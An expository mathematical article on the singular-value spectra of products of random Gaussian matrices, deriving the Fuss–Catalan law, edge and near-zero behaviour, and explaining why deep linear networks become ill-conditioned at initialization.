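# Singular values of products of random Gaussian matrices, and why deep linear networks become ill-conditioned

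## Deep linear networks and products of random matrices

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear steps. An ordinary network takes a list of n numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights, passes each entry of the result through some nonlinear function, and does the same again in the next layer. In a linear network only the multiplications remain. If the weight matrices are W₁, W₂, …, W_L, an input v comes out as Jv, where

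J = W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁

is the end-to-end matrix. L is the depth of the network and n its width. For the most part the layers here are square, n by n.

Since J is a single matrix, a one-layer network could compute everything the deep one computes. Depth still matters for training, because training adjusts the L factors and not J itself. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that these networks go through long plateaus and then sudden drops in error, much as nonlinear networks do, and that the course of learning changes with each added layer. The equations that describe training can also be solved exactly in special cases, which is rare in the theory of deep learning.

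Hanin (2021) points out in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* that the vast majority of training methods are variants of gradient descent (repeated small changes to every weight in the direction that lowers the error) from a random starting point. Under Gaussian initialization, each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution. J is therefore a product of L independent random matrices at the start of training, and probability theory can describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions. For square layers, the ratio between J's largest and smallest stretching factors grows exponentially with depth, which can slow gradient descent but does not always do so.

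### Singular values and the condition number

A matrix J turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid, and the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values of J, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ ≥ 0. *Around the circular law* (Bordenave and Chafaï, 2011) introduces singular values this way. Each singular value is the factor by which J stretches one of n mutually perpendicular input directions. The largest factor by which J scales the length of any vector is s₁, and the smallest is sₙ. The squares, x = s², are often easier to work with because they are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ and add up to the sum of the squared entries of J.

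The condition number is the ratio of the extremes,

κ = s₁ / sₙ.

A matrix with κ = 1 scales every direction equally. If κ is large, the matrix is ill-conditioned. It scales some directions by much less than others, so recovering the input from the output means amplifying those directions, along with any errors in them.

Multiplying matrices can make κ grow quickly, and two dimensions are enough to see how. Let A = diag(2, ½), the matrix that doubles the horizontal part of a vector and halves the vertical part. It turns the unit circle into an ellipse with half-axes 2 and ½, so κ = 4. Now apply A twice. The long axis of the first ellipse lies exactly along the direction that the second application stretches, and the product, diag(4, ¼), has κ = 16. If instead the ellipse makes a quarter turn between the two applications, the second A squeezes what the first one stretched. The circle comes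 back as a circle and κ = 1. For a turn through any angle θ, a short calculation gives

κ + 1/κ ≈ 9.03 + 7.03 cos 2θ.

At 45°, κ is about 8.9. For roughly three quarters of all angles, the product is worse conditioned than A alone. Cancellation happens only when the long axes are fairly close to perpendicular.

For given singular values of A and B, the condition number κ(AB) is largest when their singular vectors align. Bordenave and Chafaï give the inequality s₁(AB) ≤ s₁(A)s₁(B). Applying it to the inverse matrices bounds the smallest singular value of AB from below, so κ(AB) ≤ κ(A)κ(B). How close a long random product comes to this bound depends on how the singular vectors of successive layers align.

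### Why the weights have variance 1/n

The random weights need a scale. Suppose they have mean zero and variance c/n for some constant c. Each entry of Wv is a sum of n independent terms, one per entry of v, and its variance is (c/n)‖v‖². There are n such entries, so the expected squared length of the output is

E‖Wv‖² = c‖v‖².

The next layer is independent of the first, so it multiplies the expected squared length by c again, and after L layers the expectation is cᴸ‖v‖². Over a hundred layers, c = 1.1 multiplies the expected squared length by about 14,000, while c = 0.9 multiplies it by less than 0.00003. It stays constant only when c = 1, which is why the usual choice of variance is 1/n. The same argument applies to the transposed matrices, which carry error signals backward during training.

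The rule also fixes the expected mean of the squared singular values of J at 1, at every depth. Each column of J is the network's output for one of the n coordinate directions and has expected squared length 1, so the squared entries of J sum to n in expectation. The n squared singular values have the same sum.

That is all the rule fixes, and it is less than it may seem, because two kinds of averaging are at work.

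For a fixed input of length 1 and Gaussian weights, Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, write the squared length of the output as a product of L independent factors, one per layer. Each factor is a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom (the sum of n squared standard normal variables) divided by n, where n is the width of the network. Every factor has mean 1, so the squared length also averages 1 over random draws of the weights. But the logarithm of each factor has a mean of about −1/n, and these means add up across layers. In a network of width 10 and depth 100, the median squared length is only about 0.00003, and rare draws with very large outputs keep the mean at 1.

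The other average is over input directions within a single draw. A matrix of width 1000 with one singular value of about 31.6 and 999 zeros has a mean squared singular value of 1, the same as a matrix that preserves all lengths. Deep Gaussian products are closer to the first matrix. Saxe and colleagues computed the singular values of such products numerically at width 1000, with 500 draws at each depth. As the depth increased, most of the singular values became vanishingly small, while a long tail of very large ones remained. A random input still keeps its length on average, but only because the product strongly amplifies the small part of it that lies along a few directions.

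### One layer: Gaussian and orthogonal

A single Gaussian layer already has some of this unevenness. When n is large, the histogram of its singular values settles on a fixed curve, the quarter-circle law, with density

(1/π) √(4 − s²) for s between 0 and 2.

Drawn on suitable axes, the curve is a quarter of a circle. Isopi and Newman (1992), in *The Triangle Law for Lyapunov Exponents of Large Random Matrices*, credit the Gaussian case to the physicist Eugene Wigner and the extension to other weight distributions to Marchenko and Pastur. Changing variables from s to x = s² gives the law of the squared singular values, the Marchenko–Pastur law for square matrices:

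(1/2π) √((4 − x)/x) for x between 0 and 4.

The moments of this law are the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14, ... (Müller, Alfano and colleagues, 2013, *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering*). The first moment is the mean, which the variance rule sets to 1. The second is 2, so x has variance 2 − 1² = 1. Its standard deviation is therefore as large as its mean, and does not vanish as the layer gets wider.

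About 39 percent of the singular values are above 1, and the largest is near 2. Their density near zero is 2/π, so about 0.64nε of the n singular values lie below a small threshold ε, and the smallest should be of order 1/n. Even one square Gaussian layer therefore has a condition number of order n.

The quarter-circle law also gives a quick measure of how unequal the singular values of a product become. The product of the singular values of a square matrix is the absolute value of its determinant, and determinants multiply, so the mean of log s for J is the sum of the means for the L layers. For one wide Gaussian layer this mean is −½. The geometric mean of the singular values of J is therefore about e^(−L/2), which is 0.0067 at ten layers. Their root mean square stays near 1 as long as the network is much wider than it is deep. The two means differ only when the singular values are unequal,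 and the ratio of the root mean square to the geometric mean grows by a factor of about e^(1/2) with each layer.

Orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths and angles, so their singular values are all 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so κ = 1 at any depth. Orthogonal and Gaussian layers follow the same rule for the average squared length, so that rule alone is not enough to distinguish a perfectly conditioned start from a very badly conditioned one. Saxe and colleagues proposed that this difference in conditioning explains why training slowed with depth in their experiments when the starting weights were Gaussian but not when they were orthogonal.

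### Three regimes of depth and width

Exact results about J mostly come from taking L or n to infinity. When both go to infinity, the result can depend on which limit comes first.

If the width grows while the depth stays fixed, the random fluctuations of each layer average out and the spectrum of J converges to a fixed curve. This curve can be computed with free probability, a theory of random variables that, like matrices, do not commute. At depth L = 1, it is the Marchenko–Pastur law. *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper on networks with random weights, uses this limit to represent the informal condition L ≪ n, in which the network is much wider than it is deep. The deep linear networks that Saxe and colleagues trained had hidden layers of width 1000 and at most about a hundred layers, so L/n was at most about 0.1.

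If the depth grows while the width stays fixed, the product's singular values keep growing or shrinking exponentially, so it is more useful to study their growth rates per layer, called Lyapunov exponents. The multiplicative ergodic theorem, a result from dynamical systems theory, guarantees that these rates exist.

Hanin and Nica's chi-squared formula shows how much the order in which width n and depth L go to infinity can matter. As n goes to infinity with L fixed, each factor tends to 1, so the logarithm of the output's squared length tends to 0, whereas it falls without bound as L goes to infinity with n fixed. Neither limit is a good approximation for a network whose depth is an appreciable fraction of its width.

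In the third regime, L and n grow together. Liu, Wang and Wang (2020), in *Lyapunov exponent, universality and phase transition for products of random matrices*, classify all the cases by whether the ratio L/n tends to zero, a finite positive number, or infinity. For complex Gaussian matrices, they proved that the fluctuations of the largest singular value follow a different probability law in each case. After suitable rescaling, the overall shape of the spectrum is the same whichever limit one takes first, and the differences appear in finer detail, such as the spacing between neighboring singular values. Hanin and Jiang (2025), in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, still called the joint regime "considerably less well understood" than the other two.

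### From limit theorems to neural networks

The study of products of random matrices predates deep learning by half a century. Liu and colleagues trace it to Richard Bellman's 1954 article *Limit theorems for non-commutative operations*. Classical probability has limit theorems for sums of random numbers, and taking logarithms gives similar theorems for products of positive numbers. This doesn't work for matrices, because the order of the factors matters and the logarithm of a product is no longer a sum of logarithms. Bellman showed, for a special class of matrices with positive entries, that the expected logarithm of every entry of the product grows at the same steady rate, and he conjectured that the fluctuations around this growth are normal. In *Products of random matrices*, Furstenberg and Kesten (1960) proved the conjecture and also showed, under much broader conditions, that (1/L)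 log s₁ converges with probability 1 to a constant as the number of factors L grows at fixed width.

For decades, products of random matrices were applied in physics and engineering, for example to disordered materials, chaotic dynamics and wireless links with many antennas. They became relevant to neural networks because of a problem with training. To update an early layer, gradient descent multiplies the error at the output by the transposes of all the later weight matrices, which form another long matrix product. If its singular values are mostly tiny, the error signal dies out before it reaches the early layers; if some are huge, parts of the signal blow up. Engineers knew this as the vanishing and exploding gradient problem. Saxe and colleagues connected it, for linear networks, to the whole spectrum of the product. Earlier advice on scaling weights was based only on the length of typical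 error vectors.

Deep linear networks resemble real networks more closely than one might expect. Many real networks use the ReLU, a nonlinearity that sets negative entries to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network's Jacobian is the matrix of its output's sensitivities to small changes in the input. Hanin and Nica proved that the Jacobian of a random ReLU network has the same distribution of singular values as a product of random matrices in which a coin flip decides whether each row is set to zero. Apart from the coin flips and a compensating change of scale, this product is the end-to-end matrix of a deep linear network. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) uses such products to model a deep network's Jacobian. It proves that once the singular values of the factors are far enough apart, the dominant directions line up across products as the depth grows, as they did in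 the two-by-two example.

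## The distribution of singular values when layers are very wide

For a fixed depth L and growing width n, free probability gives the exact shape of the curve on which the singular values of J settle. The calculation works with the squared singular values x, the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, because their moments are traces. The average of xᵏ over the spectrum is

m_k = (1/n) tr (JJᵀ)ᵏ.

Write τ(A) for (1/n) tr A in the limit of large n, which is the average eigenvalue of A. Then m_k = τ((JJᵀ)ᵏ).

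### Free independence

For independent random numbers a and b, the mean of a²b² is the mean of a² times the mean of b². Large matrices require a stronger counterpart of independence, called free independence, because the eigenvalues of AB also depend on how the eigenvectors of A are oriented relative to those of B. Roughly, free independence means that the eigenvectors of A point in completely random directions relative to those of B.

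The formal definition uses traces. Take any polynomial in A and subtract a multiple of the identity so that its τ is zero, and do the same with polynomials in B. A and B are free if every product that alternates between such A-terms and B-terms also has τ = 0. This rule is enough to work out the trace of any product of As and Bs from the moments of A and B alone. For example,

τ(ABAB) = τ(A²)τ(B)² + τ(A)²τ(B²) − τ(A)²τ(B)².

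The rule holds for Gaussian layers in the limit of large width. The probability density of a Gaussian matrix W depends only on the sum of its squared entries, so rotating W leaves its distribution unchanged. Its singular vectors are therefore equally likely to point in any direction, regardless of the other layers. *Principles of operator algebras* (2022) proves that independent complex Gaussian matrices become free as their size grows, by applying the corresponding theorem for self-adjoint random matrices to their real and imaginary parts.

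As an example of the rule, let J = W₂W₁ be the product of two layers, with A = W₂ᵀW₂ and B = W₁W₁ᵀ. Moving a factor from the front of a trace to the back does not change the trace, so the second moment of JJᵀ is τ(ABAB). Each single layer has first moment 1 and second moment 2, so the formula gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If the two layers instead had identical singular values and perfectly aligned singular vectors, A would equal B and the second moment would be τ(A⁴) = 14. Random orientation therefore removes most of the inequality among the singular values that alignment would produce, though the second moment is still larger than the 2 of a single layer.

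### Three transforms

Higher moments of longer products soon become laborious by this method. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, used a chain of transforms to find the whole spectrum at once. The first is the Stieltjes transform of a density ρ,

G(z) = ∫ ρ(t)/(z − t) dt,

for complex z away from the real line. It contains the same information as ρ, because

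ρ(x) = −(1/π) Im G(x + iε) as ε shrinks to zero from above.

The second is the moment function, which has the moments as its coefficients:

M(z) = zG(z) − 1 = m₁/z + m₂/z² + m₃/z³ + ⋯.

The third is the S-transform. Let M⁻¹ be the inverse function of M, so that M⁻¹(M(z)) = z. Then

S(z) = (1 + z) / (z M⁻¹(z)).

The definition looks arbitrary, but it has one very useful property. If A and B are free, the S-transform of their product is

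S_AB(z) = S_A(z) S_B(z).

For the matrix that multiplies every vector by a constant c, S is the constant 1/c, and the rule reduces to ordinary multiplication of numbers. In general, S depends on z in a way that reflects how spread out the eigenvalues are.

### From one Gaussian layer to L

The moments of one Gaussian layer are the Catalan numbers, which start from C₀ = 1 and obey the recursion C_(k+1) = C₀C_k + C₁C_(k−1) + ⋯ + C_kC₀. In terms of the moment function, the recursion says that

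M = (1 + M)²/z.

Solving for z gives z = (1 + M)²/M, so the inverse function is M⁻¹(z) = (1 + z)²/z. Putting this into the definition of S leaves

S(z) = 1/(1 + z) for one layer.

Now separate the last layer from the rest by writing J = W_L K, where K is the product of the other L − 1 matrices. Moving W_L around the trace gives

tr (JJᵀ)ᵏ = tr (W_L KKᵀ W_Lᵀ)ᵏ = tr (W_LᵀW_L · KKᵀ)ᵏ.

JJᵀ therefore has the same moments, and the same S-transform, as the product of W_LᵀW_L and KKᵀ. These two matrices are free in the limit, so the last layer contributes a factor 1/(1 + z) and leaves a network with one layer fewer. Repeating the step down to the first layer gives

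S(z) = (1 + z)^(−L), and hence M⁻¹(z) = (1 + z)^(L+1)/z.

For an orthogonal layer, WᵀW is the identity and S = 1, so the layer does not affect the network's spectrum. A network with ten Gaussian and ninety orthogonal layers, in any order, has the same spectrum as a ten-layer Gaussian network.

### The Fuss–Catalan moments

To read off the moments, write u = 1/z. The formula for M⁻¹ then becomes

M = u(1 + M)^(L+1).

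This defines M only implicitly, but Lagrange inversion, a classical theorem on power series, extracts the coefficients. If M = uφ(M), the coefficient of uᵏ in M is 1/k times the coefficient of w^(k−1) in φ(w)ᵏ. Here φ(w)ᵏ = (1 + w)^((L+1)k), whose coefficients are binomial, so

m_k = (1/k) binomial((L+1)k, k−1) = binomial((L+1)k, k)/(Lk + 1).

These are the Fuss–Catalan numbers, and the distribution with these moments is the Fuss–Catalan distribution. The Catalan numbers count the ways to bracket a product of k + 1 factors two at a time. The Fuss–Catalan numbers generalize this by counting bracketings in which each bracket holds L + 1 items. Penson and Życzkowski (2011) note in *Product of Ginibre matrices* that Fuss published the general numbers well before Catalan wrote about the special case.

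| Depth L | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | m₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 55 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 176 | 3,311 |
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 15,251 | 2,727,101 |

The first moment of x stays at 1 because of how the weight variance was chosen. The second moment is L + 1, so the variance of x is L. By comparison, the product of L independent random numbers drawn from the one-layer law has second moment 2ᴸ. At ten layers this is 1,024, compared with 11 for the matrix product. The matrix product has a smaller second moment because, in a wide network, no direction is likely to be stretched the most by every layer.

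### The density

The density requires G itself. Put w = zG = 1 + M, and the equation for M turns into

w^(L+1) = z(w − 1).

The equation is quadratic in w for one layer and cubic for two. *Products of Rectangular Random Matrices* (Akemann, Ipsen and Kieburg, 2013) notes that equations of this kind have general algebraic solutions only up to L = 3. *Plancherel-Rotach formulae for average characteristic polynomials of products of Ginibre random matrices* (Neuschel, 2013) gives a trigonometric parametrization by an angle φ that works at every depth and can be derived from a triangle.

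Let z approach a real number x inside the spectrum. The relevant solutions w are then a complex conjugate pair. Take the one above the real axis and let φ be its angle. Because x is real and positive, both sides of the equation must have the same angle, so w − 1 has angle (L+1)φ. The points 0, 1 and w form a triangle with angle φ at 0 and therefore angle Lφ at w. By the law of sines,

|w| = sin((L+1)φ)/sin(Lφ) and |w − 1| = sin φ/sin(Lφ).

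The equation then gives x = |w|^(L+1)/|w − 1|, and the inversion formula for G gives the density of x as |w| sin φ/(πx). Changing variables from x to s = √x produces the formula that Pennington and colleagues took from Neuschel for deep linear networks:

s(φ) = √[ sin^(L+1)((L+1)φ) / (sin φ · sin^L(Lφ)) ],

ρ(s(φ)) = (2/π) √[ sin³φ · sin^(L−2)(Lφ) / sin^(L−1)((L+1)φ) ].

The angle φ runs from 0, at the largest singular value, to π/(L+1), where s = 0. Plotting the pairs for closely spaced values of φ in this range traces the curve.

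For a single layer, the first line becomes s = sin(2φ)/sin φ = 2 cos φ, and the second becomes ρ = (2/π) sin φ. Since sin φ = √(1 − s²/4), the density is (1/π)√(4 − s²), which is the quarter-circle law.

Neuschel also gives the fraction of singular values below s(φ) in closed form:

V = 1 − (L+1)φ/π + (L/π) · sin((L+1)φ) sin φ/sin(Lφ).

Evaluating this formula at four depths gives the following numbers.

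| Depth L | Median s | Share of s below 0.01 | Share of s above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.8% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.033 | 41% | 15% |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 89% | 3% |

The quarter-circle has a finite height at s = 0, but at L = 2 the curve rises to infinity there. The spike is narrow, and most singular values still lie between 0.1 and 2. At L = 10 the curve has a tall spike at the left and a low tail out to about 5.3. In a ten-layer network of width 1000, about 410 singular values are below 0.01 and about 150 are above 1. At a hundred layers nearly all of them are in the spike, and the roughly 30 above 1 spread out as far as 16.5.

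At a hundred layers, the median singular value is too small for a standard double-precision decomposition of J to resolve. Double-precision numbers have a relative rounding error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The error in the decomposition scales with the largest singular value, which is 16.5 here, and about half of the singular values are smaller than that error.

### How singular values pile up near zero

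The exponent of the spike comes from the same equation, w^(L+1) = x(w − 1). When x is small, w is small too, so the right-hand side is close to −x. The solution above the real axis then has length x^(1/(L+1)) and angle π/(L+1). Dividing its imaginary part by πx gives the density of x near zero:

(1/π) sin(π/(L+1)) · x^(−L/(L+1)).

At L = 1 this is 1/(π√x), the behavior of the Marchenko–Pastur law. At L = 2 it is (√3/2π) x^(−2/3), which matches the leading term of the exact two-layer density that Penson and Życzkowski derived. As layers are added, the exponent moves from −1/2 toward −1 but never reaches it. At −1 the area under the curve would become infinite, so no positive fraction of the singular values is exactly zero at any fixed depth.

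For s itself the exponent is −(L−1)/(L+1). One layer has a flat density at zero, and every further layer makes the spike steeper. Integrating shows that the share of singular values below a small threshold ε is about

((L+1)/π) sin(π/(L+1)) · ε^(2/(L+1)).

The factor in front lies between 0.64 and 1, so the power of ε matters most. With one layer, halving ε halves the share of singular values below it, but with ten layers, ε must shrink about 45-fold to halve that share. A substantial share of a deep product's singular values are therefore very small.

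This spike is stronger than the one produced by multiplying independent random numbers. The product of L independent draws from the one-layer law has a density that grows like x^(−1/2) times a power of log(1/x) as x approaches zero, which is more slowly than x^(−L/(L+1)) for every L above 1. The two distributions have the same geometric mean because determinants multiply, but the matrix product has less extreme large values and more very small ones.

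The exponent depends on the layers being square. Burda, Jarosz and colleagues (2010), in *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices*, found that only layers as narrow as the narrowest one contribute to the exponent. A network with n inputs, n outputs and hidden layers wider than n by a fixed ratio therefore keeps the exponent −1/2 at any depth.

### Comparison with simulation

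Pennington and colleagues computed the singular values of random linear networks of width 1000 at several depths, and the resulting densities matched the theoretical curves very closely. The formula thus accounts for the pile-up near zero and the long tail in Saxe and colleagues' earlier simulations. Theory and simulation also agreed for networks with two kinds of nonlinearity.

Much narrower matrices also come close to the limit. Burda and colleagues multiplied two, three and four Gaussian matrices, with input and output dimensions of only 50 and intermediate dimensions between 100 and 200. For each product, they collected a million eigenvalues of JᵀJ from 20,000 draws and reported perfect agreement with the limiting density. But these products had at most four factors, and their wider intermediate layers kept the spike near zero mild.

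Exact moments show how the error grows with depth. Akemann and colleagues calculated all moments at finite width for complex Gaussian matrices. For square layers, after rescaling the entries to variance 1/n, their second moment is

m₂ = [(n+1)^(L+1) − (n−1)^(L+1)]/(2nᴸ).

At width 1000 and depth 100 this is 101.2, against 101 in the limit. Real weights deviate more. Averaging over one real Gaussian layer at a time gives

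m₂ = [(n+2)(1 + 2/n)ᴸ − (n−1)(1 − 1/n)ᴸ]/3.

Suppose L layers of width n have independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance 1/n. As n grows with L fixed, the expected average fourth power of the singular values of their product approaches L + 1. For one layer, the exact value is 2 + 1/n. At width 1000, it is 11.06 for ten layers, close to the limit of 11, and 106.6 for a hundred layers, about 5 percent above the limit of 101. When width and depth are both 100, it is 234, more than twice the limit. The relative error depends mainly on L/n, so a width that is ample for ten layers can be too small for a hundred.

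### Who found the limit

Several groups in different fields derived the Fuss–Catalan limit. Burda and colleagues credit the polynomial equation for the moment function, in its general form for rectangular matrices, to earlier work on wireless communication. There, a signal passes through several clusters of scattering objects between transmitter and receiver, and each stage multiplies it by another random matrix. Burda and colleagues rederived the equation for physicists using the multiplication rule for free matrices.

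*Free Bessel laws* (Banica, Belinschi and colleagues, 2007) gives the free-probability result for square Gaussian matrices. It studies a two-parameter family of distributions that generalizes the Marchenko–Pastur law and includes the Fuss–Catalan distributions. Some later papers, such as *Non-crossing partitions* (2019), therefore call the Fuss–Catalan distributions "free Bessel".

Penson and Życzkowski wrote the Fuss–Catalan numbers in terms of gamma functions, which extends m_k to complex k, and then applied an inverse Mellin transform, an integral that recovers a density from its moments at complex orders. This gives an exact formula for every L, a sum of L hypergeometric functions. Unlike the parametric formula, it can be evaluated directly at a given x, but it is much more complicated. The exponent near zero is also easy to find from the extended moments. They first become infinite at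 k = −1/(L+1), as they do for a density that behaves like x^(−L/(L+1)) near zero.

Akemann and colleagues found the joint probability density of all the singular values at finite size, then took the limit of large matrices. Their method uses an integral over all unitary matrices that has a known closed form. They restricted the exact result to complex weights because the corresponding integral over orthogonal matrices, needed for real weights, has no known closed form. As the matrices grow, their formula gives the same edges of the spectrum as the polynomial equation.

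Neuschel worked with the average characteristic polynomial of the product. Its roots would be the squared singular values if there were no randomness. At large n, these roots also follow the Fuss–Catalan distribution. The angle φ first appeared in the analysis of how the polynomial oscillates between its roots.

### Weights that are not Gaussian

The S-transform derivation used the rotational symmetry of Gaussian matrices. Most other weight distributions lack this symmetry, but the limit still holds for them. Alexeev, Götze and Tikhomirov (2010), in *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Singular Values of Products of Large Rectangular Random Matrices*, proved it for independent entries with mean zero and the usual variance that satisfy a Lindeberg condition, which requires that weights larger than any fixed threshold contribute a vanishing share of the total variance as n grows. The entries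 need not have the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the expected fraction of squared singular values below x converges to its limit uniformly in x.

Uniformly distributed weights pass this test, and so do weights that are ±1/√n with equal probability. Very sparse layers can fail it. Suppose each neuron has about five nonzero incoming weights, regardless of the layer's width. To keep the variance at 1/n, those weights must stay at a fixed size of about 1/√5 as n grows, and they account for all of the variance.

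Götze, Kösters and Tikhomirov (2014), in *Asymptotic Spectra of Matrix-Valued Functions of Independent Random Matrices and Free Probability*, explain why the limiting distribution of singular values doesn't depend on the details of the weight distribution. Their proof first cuts off unusually large entries. There are so few that this changes the product by a matrix of low rank, which can shift only a small fraction of the singular values. The proof then replaces the remaining entries with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and variance, and shows that the total effect on the spectrum vanishes as n grows. Once every entry is Gaussian, rotational symmetry can be used again, and the S-transform gives the limiting distribution.

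The same limit can hold even when the layers are not independent. In *Asymptotic distribution of singular values of powers of random matrices* (2010), Alexeev, Götze and Tikhomirov studied the power Wᴸ of a single random matrix, which is the end-to-end matrix of a network whose L layers all share the same weights. If the entries of W are independent draws from one distribution with a finite fourth moment, the squared singular values of Wᴸ have the same limiting Fuss–Catalan distribution as those of a product of L independent matrices. The proof shows that their moments converge to the Fuss–Catalan numbers.

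All of these theorems describe what fraction of the singular values falls in a given range. Ipsen (2015), in *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices*, notes that free probability methods only describe this overall density. A few singular values out of a thousand can change a lot without visibly changing the density, so other tools are needed to study the spacing between neighboring values and the size of the smallest one.

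## The largest singular value and the long upper tail

In a wide network, the spectrum of J has a definite upper edge, which follows from the inverse moment function M⁻¹(z) = (1 + z)^(L+1)/z. When x is above every squared singular value, M(x) = 1/x + m₂/x² + ⋯ is positive and shrinks as x grows. As z rises from zero, x = (1 + z)^(L+1)/z falls from infinity to a minimum, then rises again as the numerator grows. This minimum is the upper edge of the spectrum. For smaller positive x, no positive z solves the equation, and the relevant solutions are the complex ones that gave the density.

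To find the minimum, set the derivative of log x to zero:

(L+1)/(1 + z) = 1/z, so z = 1/L.

Putting this back gives

x_max = (L+1)^(L+1)/L^L.

Pérez Castillo's *Statistical Mechanics of Random Matrices* (2026) sets this calculation as an exercise and gives 27/4 as the answer for two layers. Since (1 + 1/L)^L tends to e, the edge is about eL in a deep network. The approximation e(L + ½) is closer, within 2 percent even for a single layer.

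| Depth L | Largest x | Largest s | 2ᴸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 2.60 | 4 |
| 5 | 14.9 | 3.86 | 32 |
| 10 | 28.5 | 5.34 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 273 | 16.5 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The last column shows what s₁ would be if every layer stretched the same direction by its maximum factor of 2. The layers' random orientations prevent nearly all of this growth.

The largest singular value is the square root of x_max, so it grows as the square root of depth, roughly √(eL). Going from 10 layers to 100 multiplies it by 3.1. Pennington and colleagues write that the largest singular value grows linearly with depth, but their own formula gives linear growth for its square. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) cites a related formula from that paper and repeats the error. The error doesn't affect the 2025 paper's argument,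 which only needs growth slower than exponential, but it matters for anyone using the numbers. Linear growth from s₁ = 2 at one layer would give 200 at 100 layers instead of 16.5. Because the largest singular value grows so slowly, any exponential growth of the condition number has to come from the smallest singular value.

### Whether the largest singular value sits at the edge

A few singular values can lie beyond the edge of the density without visibly changing it, so the largest singular value need not converge to that edge. Nait Saada and Naderi (2024), in *A simple proof of almost sure convergence for the largest singular value*, rule out such outliers for Gaussian layers by extending Stuart Geman's 1980 argument for one layer.

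Take any threshold t above x_max. The kth power of the largest x is at most the sum of the kth powers of all n values, so Markov's inequality gives

P(s₁² ≥ t) ≤ n m_k/tᵏ,

where m_k is now the expected moment at width n. This moment grows with k roughly like x_max^k. The bound therefore behaves like n(x_max/t)ᵏ, and choosing k = 3 log n/log(t/x_max) makes it about 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum over all widths, so with probability 1 the largest value exceeds t at only finitely many of them. It cannot stay below the edge either, because a positive fraction of the singular values lies just under it.

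The delicate step is controlling m_k when k grows with n. Nait Saada and Naderi state their theorem for real weights but use Akemann and colleagues' exact moments for complex weights. The limit is the same in both cases.

Dadoun and colleagues extend the result beyond Gaussian weights. They study products in which coin flips switch off rows, as in a ReLU network, and compare independent weights of any distribution with Gaussian weights of the same variance. At fixed depth, the ratio between the largest singular values of the two products tends to 1 as the width n grows. The proof replaces the weights with Gaussian ones one layer at a time, holding the other layers fixed, and also works without the coin flips. It requires the root mean square of the largest weight in the network to shrink slightly faster than 1/log⁴ n.

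This condition is stricter than the one for the density because a layer's largest singular value is at least as big as its largest weight, so a single huge weight is enough to create a stray singular value. Suppose the weights are draws from a fixed distribution divided by √n, and the chance of a draw larger than y falls like 1/y⁴. The largest of the n² draws is then of order √n, so the largest weight does not shrink as n grows. Nait Saada and Naderi note that, for one layer, convergence to the edge requires a finite fourth moment, which this distribution just fails to have.

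### The variance, and layers that are not Gaussian

The Fuss–Catalan moments give x a variance of exactly L. The S-transform explains why the answer is so simple. Let a layer have squared singular values with mean 1 and variance V, so that their second moment is 1 + V. Inverting the series for M term by term gives

M⁻¹(z) = 1/z + (1 + V) + ⋯, and therefore S(z) = 1 − Vz + ⋯.

Multiplying L such functions gives 1 − LVz + ⋯, so the variance of x in the product is LV. Variances add across layers, as they do for sums of independent numbers. A Gaussian layer has V = 1, so the variance for L Gaussian layers is L, and an orthogonal layer has V = 0. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, derive a version of this result that includes nonlinearities. In a ReLU network with the usual compensating scale, the variance is L for orthogonal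 weights and 2L for Gaussian ones.

The same expansion locates the upper edge for other kinds of layer. In a deep product the minimum of M⁻¹ occurs at small z, where S(z)ᴸ is close to e^(−VLz), so

M⁻¹(z) = (1 + z)/(z S(z)ᴸ) ≈ e^(VLz)/z.

This is smallest at z = 1/(VL), where it equals eVL. Deng and Zhong (2017) prove in *Continuity and growth of free multiplicative convolution semigroups* that the edge divided by L tends to eV whenever the squared singular values of one layer are bounded and have mean 1. So s₁ generally grows as the square root of L for wide layers whose singular values are not all equal, and the Gaussian distribution only sets the constant. Halving V lowers the largest singular value of a very deep product by a factor of √2.

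### What "heavy tail" means here

The histograms that Saxe and colleagues computed have a long tail of large singular values. At fixed depth, the spectrum of J stops at x_max, all its moments are finite, and making the network wider does not push the largest value further out. The tail is therefore not heavy in the usual statistical sense, which refers to distributions such as power laws that extend to infinity, where high moments are infinite and the largest of n samples keeps growing with n.

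What a deep product does have is a density close to 1/(Lx) over a range that widens with depth, with a cutoff near eL. To derive this, start from the parametrization of Liu and colleagues. They replace Neuschel's angle φ by θ = (L+1)φ, which runs from 0 at the upper edge to π at x = 0, whatever the depth. In the notation used here,

log x = (L+1) log sin θ − L log sin(θ − θ/(L+1)) − log sin(θ/(L+1)),

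and the density of log x is

sin θ · sin(θ/(L+1)) / [π sin(θ − θ/(L+1))].

Now fix θ and let L grow. The small angle θ/(L+1) is close to its own sine, and L log sin(θ − θ/(L+1)) is close to L log sin θ − θ cot θ. The two formulas reduce to

x ≈ L · (sin θ/θ) · e^(θ cot θ), density of log x ≈ θ/(πL).

Dividing the second by x converts it to a density for x itself:

ρ(x) ≈ (θ/π) · 1/(Lx).

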